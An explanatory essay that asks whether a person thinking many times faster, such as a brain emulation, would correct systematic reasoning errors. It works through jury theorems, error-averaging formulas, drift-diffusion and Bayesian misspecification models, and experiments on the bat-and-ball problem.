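# Whether faster thinking by one person overcomes reasoning errors and the limits of search

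## What does it mean to speed up one person's thinking?

Philosophers and computer scientists who write about the limits of intelligence sometimes imagine a person who thinks many times faster than before but whose mind is otherwise unchanged. The person has the same memories, knowledge, habits and blind spots. The speedup factor, k, is how many times faster the person now thinks. Subjective time is the thinking time the person experiences, which equals clock time multiplied by k.

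At a speedup of k = 1,000, one day gives the person about 2.7 years of subjective time, and at k = 1,000,000 it gives about 2,700 years, roughly the time since Homer.

| Speedup factor (k) | One minute | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4.2 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 114 years | 2,700 years |

These figures assume a thinker who never sleeps. Someone who still sleeps a third of the time, as the same person presumably would, gets about 1.8 waking years out of a day at k = 1,000.

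Nobody knows how to speed up thinking in a living brain. The usual concrete example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces one particular brain and runs on hardware much faster than neurons. The standard reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that could outthink people. *On the potential of superfast minds*, a post by the blogger Milan, quotes Bostrom's estimates that an emulation at k = 10,000 could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one at k = 1,000,000 could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a four-hour afternoon at k = 10,000 gives about four and a half years of thinking time, and an eight-hour day at k = 1,000,000 gives a little over 900 years. Bostrom also writes that at k = 10,000 a falling teacup would seem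 to take several hours to reach the carpet, but a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about 75 minutes.

The factor of a million has some basis in hardware costs. In *Fast Em Bosses*, the economist Robin Hanson guesses that doubling the speed of an emulated person would roughly double the cost of the hardware, up to perhaps a million times human speed, and that further gains would cost disproportionately more.

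### Sooner, or more thought

Speed is meaningful only relative to something else. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, finds that if an agent and its surroundings accelerate at the same rate, there is no net effect without an outside clock. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains that a speedup can mean that more events of one kind happen relative to others, or that an event happens before one it used to follow.

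People often confuse these two meanings when they talk about thinking. Suppose a candidate with k = 1,000 sits a three-hour exam, and her answers reach the paper without delay. If she does exactly the thinking she would have done anyway, she finishes in about eleven seconds and hands in the same script with the same mistakes. If she uses the full three hours, she has 3,000 hours, or 125 days, to think, and the script may well be different.

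Here c(t) is the conclusion a person holds after t hours of thinking about a problem at normal speed, and k is the factor by which their thinking is sped up. If the amount of thought is fixed at T hours' worth, the person still reaches c(T), but in T/k hours. If the deadline is fixed at D hours, the person reaches c(kD) instead of c(D). Speed therefore changes the conclusion only when the deadline is fixed and c(kD) differs from c(D), which it may not.

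Hutter similarly argues that more computing power leads to better decisions only if the decision procedure uses it well. His example is the anytime algorithm, a program that has an answer ready whenever its user stops it and tends to improve that answer the longer it runs. Given unlimited computation, some algorithms reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, their answers stop improving before they reach it.

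Thinking faster can improve the outcome without changing the conclusion, because some conclusions are more useful when reached earlier. Sandberg gives the example of a diagnosis made in time for doctors to treat a disease before it becomes serious. Similarly, a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event it predicts.

A conclusion depends on what a person has seen as well as on how long she has thought. Speeding up a thinker is equivalent to slowing down the world around her, so she gets less new information per hour of thought. An investor who deliberates for a week also gets a week of news. At k = 1,000, the same deliberation takes ten minutes, during which there is hardly any news. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones because they may rest on little data. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, but allows that there might be a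 limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. The fixed-deadline comparison avoids this complication because both thinkers have seen the same events and differ only in how much they have thought about them.

A comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, considers what would happen if everybody thought ten times faster by imagining instead that physics ran ten times slower. A day would last 240 hours and might include eight sleeps. Crops would take ten times as long to grow, and computers would feel about as fast as those of the mid-2000s. Another commenter noted that even a superintelligent drug developer would, at least at first, have to wait years to see what happened to the patients.

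### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom treats speed as one of three forms that a greatly superior intelligence could take. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Pablo and Leo's companion entry, *Quality superintelligence*, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

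The person in the thought experiment has only speed, and can do different kinds of work from a collective. Parallel work can be split among many thinkers at once. To add up a long list of numbers, for example, people can add pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, until one total remains. Serial work has steps that must follow one another. An astronomer calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on each other needs each position before working out the next. Grace gives the small example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at k = 10 would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives larger examples. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees will write an operating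 system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move.

All this suggests to Grace that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task and loses less to communication. She then offers the counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, which lets them do a lot more productive thinking than a single person could. She answers that a single fast system could also use varied approaches at different times.

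That answer is sound for fast systems in general, but much less clearly so for one particular person, because the thought experiment leaves her habits unchanged. She can learn, and she can try a second approach in her second subjective year. But she draws that approach from the same stock of ideas as the first, and a colleague with different training might have started somewhere she would never have looked.

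Quality is harder to define. AISafety.info illustrates it with an untestable guess that ten thousand average physicists would probably fail to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. In Grace's summary, Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough mind could presumably work out how to build a better one and hand the problem over. The thought experiment excludes that route by stipulation, since it concerns only what the original mind can do with more time.

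The line between speed and quality is still unclear, because speed can produce quality. Another commenter on the post pointed out that a low error rate looks like a mark of quality, yet an experimenter can lower it just by running more trials.

### What a factor of 100 would do

Would a hundredfold speedup make a foolish person wise? People who have argued the point divide sharply.

Skeptics argue that someone who makes systematic reasoning errors would go on making them, only a hundred times faster. Vernor Vinge made the same point with his remark about a dog's mind running at very high speed. Skeptics accept that doubling an able person's speed would make her look cleverer, because she would solve hard problems in half the time. But they think she could already solve those problems, so the speed would raise only her output.

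People who think speed can overcome these limits start from the arithmetic. At k = 100, a week becomes almost two years. The six hours allowed for the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for university students, become 600, or 25 days without sleep. A three-minute limit on an intelligence-test item becomes five hours. It is hard to believe that an ordinary person would score no better with that much time. They add that speed can make up for mistakes if the thinker tests and corrects each idea. Robotic fingers can dribble a table-tennis ball using only fast cameras, fast motors and crude calculations, because they correct each error before it matters.

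The robot analogy is weaker than it seems because the robot's sensors and motors are fast as well as its calculations, while only the person's thinking is accelerated. She has to wait a hundred subjective days for a test that takes one day of clock time, so she can test quickly only what she can test in her head. Doubters also argue that a person who ignores feedback gains nothing from more rounds of it.

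Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two cases. The Putnam argument is about a candidate who has a fixed deadline and fails for lack of time. The doubters have in mind a candidate who fails for some other reason and would fail again with more time. Five hours on a three-minute puzzle will help someone who had to guess as time ran out, but it may not help someone who misread the rule in the first ten seconds and never doubted that reading. We need evidence to tell how many real failures are of each kind, and collecting it requires exact terms.

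### Terms for error and search

A systematic error skews the result the same way on every attempt. Someone who never allows for parking when planning a journey will arrive late however many times he reworks the plan. A random error varies from one attempt to the next and so tends to cancel over many attempts. A shopkeeper who adds a long column of figures by hand may slip in a different place on each pass. With extra subjective time she can add the column nine times, and the total that keeps coming up is very likely the right one.

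Self-validation means judging one's own conclusion by the same beliefs and methods that produced it. A man who believes that "seperate" is the correct spelling will miss the error however many times he rereads his letter. An external check is a test that does not depend on the reasoner's own judgement, such as an experiment, another person's review, or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof). A weather forecaster gets one every day by comparing the forecast with the actual weather.

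Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) illustrates the importance of feedback with James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters perform well and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn the result, while analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out whether they were right. Sotala notes that practice without feedback can mean repeating the same mistakes. Faster thinking makes learning from feedback harder in one respect, because most external checks still take the same amount of real time, so a forecaster at k = 1,000 would wait 2.7 subjective years to check a forecast for the next day.

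Sometimes a thinker makes no false step but still never reaches the right answer. The search space is the set of all candidate answers or lines of thought that a problem allows. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 possible combinations, and a patient thief can try them all. Bostrom gives the example of a five-line proof in a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, where 3,125 combinations cover every possibility. A search is incomplete if it ends before the thinker has considered every relevant candidate. A woman looking for her keys may have to leave for work before she gets to the bedroom, or she may search the whole house and never think of the coat she lent to her sister. More time would let her search the bedroom, but it wouldn't by itself make her think of the coat.

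A stopping rule is whatever makes a thinker end a search. Parents choosing a baby's name might keep considering names until the deadline for registering the birth, or they might stop at the first name that feels right. If their thinking speeds up by a factor of k, parents who use the deadline get through k times as many names, while parents who stop at the first name that feels right choose the same name sooner and leave the rest of their subjective time unused.

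## Does a faster thinker reach the same conclusions, only sooner?

A shopkeeper who adds up a column nine times and trusts the most common total assumes she gets the right total more often than any particular wrong one. She does if her mistakes fall in different places each time. But if the column contains a smudged 7 that she usually reads as a 1, the most common total will be six too low, and she will be more sure of it after nine passes than after one.

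### Repeating an attempt

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and a person attempts it several times and settles on the answer she gets most often. Each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of how the others turn out. With three attempts, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so she ends up right 64.8% of the time. Her accuracy rises to about 75% with 11 attempts and 98% with 101. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, her accuracy falls just as steeply with more attempts.

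| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% |

If one attempt takes all the time she has at normal speed, she needs a speedup of k = 101 to make 101 attempts. So a hundredfold speedup could turn a mediocre judge into an excellent one, or into one who is almost always wrong. She can't tell which has happened from her own tally, because about 61 of the 101 attempts will typically agree either way, and that agreement only measures how consistent she is.

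The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the optimistic half of this for juries in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the modern version of Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that jurors judge independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. In the thought experiment, the jurors correspond to one person's successive attempts.

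With more than two options, the requirement is weaker. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that the most popular answer in a large enough group is still almost certain to be right, provided each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one. So someone who is right only 30% of the time will almost certainly reach the right answer if she repeats the problem enough times and takes her most common answer, as long as her errors are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers. This method fails if she gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time.

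Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent is a poor fit for one person's repeated attempts at a question. Even jurors who never speak to each other can make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness, learned the same way of reasoning about evidence, or sat in the same stuffy room. One person's attempts share all of these influences, and she also remembers her previous answer.

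People are better at some problems than others. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of problems, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, which mislead her. Her average is 60%. If she makes 11 attempts at each problem and takes the majority answer, she gets about 71% of them right, and with 101 attempts about 75%. More attempts can't raise her score above 75%, because they make her more consistently wrong on the problems that mislead her.

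Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general theorem of this kind. Under their assumptions, majority accuracy rises with group size but levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence and circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. Researchers have measured similar ceilings by sampling language models many times.

A question can mislead an able person just by being very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel judging whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Evidence that fits 2.3 also fits 2.2 and 2.4, so a sensible panellist will usually answer no. If the true answer is yes, adding panellists makes the wrong verdict more likely.

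Condorcet's optimism might be justified in one setting, where several doctors each run their own test on a patient. Every new doctor brings new information, so a large enough group could approach certainty, assuming that nothing about the patient spoils all the tests at once. A person who thinks faster but runs no more tests gets only more interpretations of the results she already has. This matters less in mathematics, where the answer follows from logic without further observations, but a faster thinker may still misread the problem in the same way each time.

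### How much error averaging leaves

Many questions have numerical answers, and an answer to one of these can be nearly right. Suppose a driver never allows for parking when he plans a journey, and his estimates are 3 minutes too short on average, a systematic error of b = 3. His individual estimates vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ = 4, so their variance is σ² = 16. His estimates for the same journey are also correlated, perhaps because the roads looked clear that morning and remembering this affects every estimate he makes that day. Suppose the correlation between any two of them is ρ = 0.25.

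If he averages n attempts, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The b² term appears because every attempt has the same 3-minute shortfall, so the average has it too. The rest is the variance of the average. The variance of the sum of n attempts is made up of n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With one attempt, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. With ten it is 9 + 16 × 0.325 = 14.2, and with a hundred it is 13.12. It never falls below 13, which is the 9 from the systematic error plus the 4 that the attempts share. Averaging can remove at most 12 of the original 25, and ten attempts remove 10.8. His typical error (the square root) falls from 5 minutes to about 3.8 with ten attempts, and can't fall below about 3.6. If he uses his extra time only to repeat the estimate, k = 10 gives him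 nearly all the benefit of k = 1,000,000.

If b and ρ are both zero, the expected squared error falls to 16/n, so a hundred attempts reduce the typical error to 0.4 minutes and a million reduce it to about a quarter of a second. Anyone who expects averaging to eliminate error is assuming something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumption of no bias both essential to the mathematical result and suspicious.

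Averages can be very accurate when the errors come from different people. In 1906 Francis Galton collected cattle fair visitors' guesses of an ox's slaughtered weight, and the middle guess was within 0.8% of the truth. Those guesses drew on many people's eyesight and experience of oxen, whereas one visitor guessing hundreds of times would have had only their own. People's second guesses tend to repeat some of the error in their first.

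The driver can lower his floor of 13 only by doing something other than repeating the same estimate. If he times enough real journeys, he can learn that his estimates are 3 minutes short and add 3 minutes to each, which lowers the floor to 4. Thinking faster doesn't shorten those journeys. He could also lower ρ by working from a map on one attempt and from memory on the next. At a high k he has time to do this, but he may not think of it.

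### Waiting until the evidence is strong enough

The calculations so far assume that the number of attempts is fixed in advance, but people often stop when they feel sure enough. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which applies to quick choices between two options. According to *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, Ratcliff proposed the model as an extension of earlier random-walk models.

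In the model, a person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the correct option pushes the total up and evidence for the other option pushes it down. The total moves at an average rate v, the drift, while random noise with variance s² per unit of time jostles it about. She makes the correct choice if the total reaches an upper boundary at +a, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. The boundaries are a stopping rule, since she goes on gathering evidence for as long as the total lies between them. Her chance of choosing correctly is

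1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

The table sets s = 1 and compares a drift of 0.2 towards the correct option with an equal drift towards the wrong one.

| Distance to each boundary (a) | Correct, v = 0.2 | Correct, v = −0.2 | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 48 |

Moving the boundaries ten times further out raises a person's accuracy from 60% to 98%, but she takes about 49 times as long to decide. If the drift points the wrong way, the same extra time makes her almost certain to choose wrongly. With no drift, she is right half the time wherever the boundaries are, and at a = 10 she takes 100 units of time on average to decide.

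Time doesn't appear in the formula for accuracy. Suppose all the evidence comes from inside her head, as when she tries to recall which of two cities is larger. Speeding up her thinking multiplies both v and s² by k, so their ratio stays the same, and she makes the same choice with the same reliability in 1/k of the time. If she is watching something happen on a screen, the evidence arrives no faster than before, so she may not save any time. She becomes more accurate only if she also requires more evidence before deciding. Someone who stops only when time runs out, like the parents who consider names until the deadline, will do that automatically.

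A person can lean towards the wrong option in two ways, and extra evidence corrects only one of them, a prejudice that starts her total closer to the wrong boundary. If she starts halfway to the wrong boundary, with v = 0.2 and a = 1, she chooses correctly only 33% of the time. If she keeps the same starting point but the boundaries move out to 10, she is right 98% of the time, because the drift towards the correct option eventually outweighs her initial prejudice.

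The other way is to misread the evidence as it comes in. *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* applies the model to people judging whether moving dots are heading left or right, and makes the drift proportional to the strength of the motion minus an offset for bias. If someone's offset favours left and the dots move only weakly to the right, her total will drift left on average, so the longer she waits, the more likely she is to say left.

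*A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* cites a large body of work in which drift-diffusion models match how people behave in two-choice tasks. These tasks involve brief decisions about simple stimuli, so the results are weak grounds for applying the model to a year of deliberation, during which a person might stop and ask whether her evidence is reliable.

### Learning when the truth is not on the list

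A perfectly logical reasoner, such as a Bayesian learner, might do better. She starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability. After every observation, she raises the probabilities of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the others. If the true hypothesis is on her list, then under fairly mild conditions she ends up believing it.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the case where none of a learner's hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, as observations accumulate, the learner's belief narrows to the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar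 result for much richer families of hypotheses.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a small example that can be restated with a bent coin. The learner thinks the coin lands heads either four-fifths of the time (hypothesis A) or half the time (hypothesis B), but it actually lands heads two-thirds of the time. The divergence from the truth is about 0.021 for A and 0.025 for B (in base-10 logarithms), so A is slightly closer and the learner eventually becomes certain of it.

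She becomes certain even though the data plainly don't fit. Suppose she starts with even odds and sees 900 tosses, of which exactly 600 are heads. She should now favour A by about 1,200 to one. But if A were true she would expect 720 heads, give or take about 12, so the actual count is ten standard deviations away from what her favourite hypothesis predicts. Bayes' rule has compared A with B, found A less bad, and gone no further. (Real runs of tosses wander, and because A is only barely the closer of the two, luck could keep B ahead for thousands of tosses.)

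Berk's result is about what happens when a learner gets more data. Once she has her 900 tosses and her two hypotheses, the correct odds are fixed, and thinking a thousand times faster only gets her to them sooner. The theorem doesn't carry over to new lines of thought, because a person's thoughts, unlike the tosses, aren't independent draws from the world.

More thought could also help a person come up with new hypotheses. Someone with time to spare might notice that neither hypothesis fits the 600 heads and wonder whether the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. Berk's learner can't do that because her list of hypotheses is fixed from the start, so his theorem supports the pessimists only about thinkers who never add to their lists. Whether real people add to theirs when they have more time is a psychological question that can't be settled by a theorem about Bayesian updating.

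Sometimes several hypotheses on the list fit equally well. Berk gives an example in which the learner's belief never settles among them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker trying to explain a stalled career. She may have no ability, or she may have real ability that bad circumstances cancel out exactly, and she can't tell which from her record. Jin proves that as the data accumulate, she becomes confident that she lacks ability, even though both explanations fit the data equally well. That explanation needs one coincidence (her ability is exactly zero), while the other needs two, since her ability and her circumstances must each take one exact value.

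Two learners can also end up disagreeing after seeing the same data. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied people who are slightly unsure how reliable their evidence is and start with slightly different beliefs about its reliability. In the example that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* reproduces, any long-run pattern that convinces one learner looks uninformative to the other. Each expects to learn the truth but never to agree with the other.

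### When early conclusions steer later thought

Comparing thinking to repeated attempts or coin tosses leaves out how a person's conclusion on Monday affects what they think about on Tuesday. Two people with the same mind, evidence and amount of time can reach different conclusions because they happened to start differently.

In one model from the literature on juries, each juror copies an opinion leader's judgment with some fixed probability. Applied to one person's repeated attempts at a two-option problem, the model shows how her first answer can mislead her later ones, even if she usually thinks afresh. Suppose she is right 60% of the time when she thinks afresh, but repeats her first answer on a quarter of her later attempts. Each later attempt is then right 70% of the time if her first answer was right, but only 45% of the time if it was wrong.

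After enough attempts, the majority will almost certainly agree with her first answer, so her accuracy stays at 60% whether she makes a thousand attempts or a million. Two copies of her working separately would reach opposite conclusions 48% of the time, however long they worked. Her accuracy approaches 100% only if her copying rate is below one in six, because fresh thinking then eventually outweighs a wrong first answer.

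Early conclusions can also determine what evidence a person gets to see. Jin mentions a monopolist whose sales at her current price fit several demand curves. If she believes that customers would leave at any higher price, she never raises it, and her sales never contradict her. Thinking harder about the same sales figures can't help her much. The same thing can happen in pure thought. A mathematician who decides in her first week that a conjecture is true may spend the next ten subjective years attempting proofs and never look for a counterexample, which she might have found in a month if she had doubted the conjecture from the start.

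Some thinking may never settle on a final conclusion. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth can switch between actions forever, because the results of each action make another one look better. If a person's thinking behaves like that, her conclusion depends on where she is in the cycle at the deadline. Thinking a thousand times faster would take her through more cycles by then, and she might end on the same answer or a different one.

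### Questions without an outside answer

There is a fact about whether the conjecture that the mathematician and her twin are studying is true, but questions about what to value may be different. On a popular view in ethics, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value if she were better informed and had thought everything through. Speeding up her thinking seems like a good way to find out what that is. Carlsmith once leaned towards this view but came to doubt, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), that it can do what people want from it.

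One of his worries is that a person might read every book and have every experience, yet end up with different values depending on which came first. If an orator persuades her that two plus two is five, he has misled her, because arithmetic doesn't depend on her opinion. But on this view, the endpoint of her reflection makes something valuable for her, so if different orders lead to different endpoints, she has nothing further to check them against.

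Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. She now thinks reading it would be brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had helped her see the truth. At k = 1,000,000 she has time to read it and everything else ever written, but having the time doesn't settle whether a proper process of reflection includes the novel.

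The faster thinker might hope to settle the matter by reflecting on how to reflect. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. Any stopping point looks arbitrary. Asking whether the process approves of itself doesn't help either, since a process that made him care only about paperclips could also leave him grateful for the change.

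Carlsmith still sees some use in extra thought. Different routes of reflection might converge, and even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. For example, he thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible, so he can rule that out. He also describes a ghost version of himself that has unlimited time and patience and can travel anywhere and see anything, but is not much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind. Apart from the travel, the ghost is very close to the accelerated person. Carlsmith trusts its advice a lot, partly because it is still so recognisably him. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost copying and modifying itself and becoming harder for him to understand, and he holds that in the end he has to choose which of these possible selves to listen to.

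People who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks can reject this conclusion. In their view, reflecting on values can move a person towards the truth or away from it, like the drift in a decision. They still face the practical problem that nobody has an external check on moral conclusions comparable to timing a journey or counting heads.

### When extra thought changes a conclusion

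Extra thinking time can change a person's conclusion only if her stopping rule lets her use it and she does something different with it. When ρ = 1, her thousandth attempt is a copy of her first. Otherwise, she might avoid repeating a slip, reach a later step in a long calculation, or consider a hypothesis that wasn't on her list. What she finds must also be able to outweigh what she already believes, and it won't if she keeps deferring to her first answer.

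When all of that holds, her conclusion may change, but it needn't improve. Compare a person whose independent attempts are right 60% of the time with one whose attempts are right 40% of the time. Given enough attempts, each abandons her first answer in 40% of cases for the one most of her attempts support. The more accurate person abandons wrong answers, while the less accurate person abandons right ones. Since both have a clear majority of their own attempts in support, a person needs an external check to find out which of the two she is, or at least a method that makes different errors from her own.

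## Do people correct systematic errors when they think for longer?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

The psychologist Shane Frederick included the problem in his Cognitive Reflection Test (2005), three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. It is a convenient example of a systematic error because nearly everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. Anyone who finished school can do the algebra and check an answer by adding the two prices, so if extra thinking time corrects any systematic errors, it should correct this one.

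### Paying people to think harder

One way to make people think for longer is to pay them for correct answers. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues did this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of another kind for a chance at a bonus. The bonus was $1.30 in some sessions and in others $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

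The students faced four kinds of problem. Two questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat and ball with prices in shillings. Others tested whether people take account of how common something is (the base rate). One asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, if 1% of women her age have it, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is just under 8%, far lower than people tend to guess. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer and about 95 of the 990 without it will test positive, so 8 in 103 women who test positive have cancer.

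The card questions, known as the Wason selection task, asked which of four cards a person needs to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the cards show 3, 8, green and brown. The correct choices are the 8 and the brown card, but people often turn over the green card instead of the brown one. The fourth kind of problem tested anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students used their phone number and year of birth to produce a number close to 20 or 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time.

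Enke and colleagues gave the base-rate and card problems in both an abstract and a more familiar version, which made six tasks in all. The familiar card problem asked which of four people in a bar to check for underage drinking. The students with the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question, or about 72 seconds more on average, but got few extra answers right.

| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 bonus | Seconds per question, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
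|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, familiar | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, familiar | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test, about 0.2 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Anchoring didn't weaken. With either bonus, raising the starting number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%.

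The sample was large enough for the null results on the abstract versions to rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points. The results on the familiar versions are less conclusive, since a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible.

Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results. These forecasters knew how the students in the experiment had done without a bonus. They correctly expected errors to persist, but on average predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the actual results, and nine-tenths of those were too high.

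Enke and colleagues suggest that performance improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test because its wrong answers are relatively easy to disprove. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and see that the total is too high. But a student who thinks that the green card tests the rule has no similar check, and can go over the same reasoning carefully without finding anything wrong. They think that solving most of these problems requires looking at them the right way, and that effort doesn't easily lead people to do that.

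The times that individual students took weakly support this reading. Among students with the same incentive, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. That figure may understate the benefit of an extra minute of thought, since students may spend longer on questions they find hard.

The students also stopped by choice, since none of them used the full 100 minutes allowed for the whole experiment. On a confidence scale from 0 to 7, they averaged 6.2 for both the card questions and the Cognitive Reflection Test, with little or no difference between the bonuses. People that confident have little reason to keep thinking, even if they can think faster.

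### Fifty versions of one problem

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, tested the effect of repetition instead of money. They gave 62 people fifty versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour, each with a different story. In one version, a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats in total, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats they have. Participants chose from four answers (here 40, 60, 10 and 20), and nobody told them whether they were right.

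Participants answered each version twice. They had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to work anything out. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer. Psychologists call this the two-response method, and use it to separate a person's first hunch from the answer they reach after thinking. The deadline depends on how long the problem takes to read. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, allowed three seconds for the first answer to base-rate problems.

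Of the 62 participants, 38 (61%) got both answers wrong on most versions from start to finish. Another 10 (16%) started out wrong but discovered the solution before the twentieth version. The remaining 14 (23%) gave the right final answer to the first version and mostly stayed right. Some of them may have known the solution already, because 17 participants recognised the original problem and gave its correct answer at the end.

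Each version offered four answers, including the right one. Anyone who tried 20 cats would have found that 320 dogs and 20 cats make 340. The 38 people who stayed wrong could therefore have tested every answer, with as much time as they wanted. Participants whose final answer was wrong almost always chose the one that corresponds to 10 cents, which accounted for all the wrong final answers on the first version and 98% on the last. For the 38 people who stayed wrong, relying on their most common kind of answer would not have corrected the mistake.

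Raoelison and De Neys mixed in fifty control problems whose obvious answer is correct, such as how many cats there are if there are 340 dogs and cats in total and 300 are dogs. Participants got 99% of these right, so boredom doesn't explain the result.

The timing of the insights suggests that further repetition would have helped few people. Of the 48 who started out wrong, 10 found the solution within the first 19 versions. At that rate, about a dozen more would have found it in the remaining 31, but none did. Perhaps the people who could discover the solution this way had already done so, or perhaps the rest had settled into a routine. Some evidence for a routine is that participants who answered wrongly took about 0.7 seconds longer over their final answer to the first bat-and-ball version than over a control problem, but only about 0.4 seconds longer by the last.

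The experiment is a better test of repeated attempts than of long thought. Participants answered 110 problems in about an hour, or about 33 seconds each, including the memory task. They could have spent ten minutes on any version, but most had no reason to think they needed to.

### Whether correct answers take time

Once people had reached the right answer by thinking through one or two versions of the problem, they usually answered later versions correctly within the five-second limit.

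Other studies using the two-response method suggest that many people answer correctly at once even without that practice. *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) cites several in which most people who finished with a correct answer had started with it. If that is generally true, most correct answers to such problems come in the first few seconds, and thinking for longer adds relatively few.

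On the bat-and-ball problem itself, some people correct their first answer when they think for longer, but many don't. Of the 14 people who gave Raoelison and De Neys a correct final answer to the first version, only 5 had been right in their first hunch. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) reports a pilot study in which 88 people answered the original problem quickly and then again after reflection. Eight were right the first time and 28 the second time, so at least 20 people corrected a wrong answer. The other 60 were still wrong after reflection.

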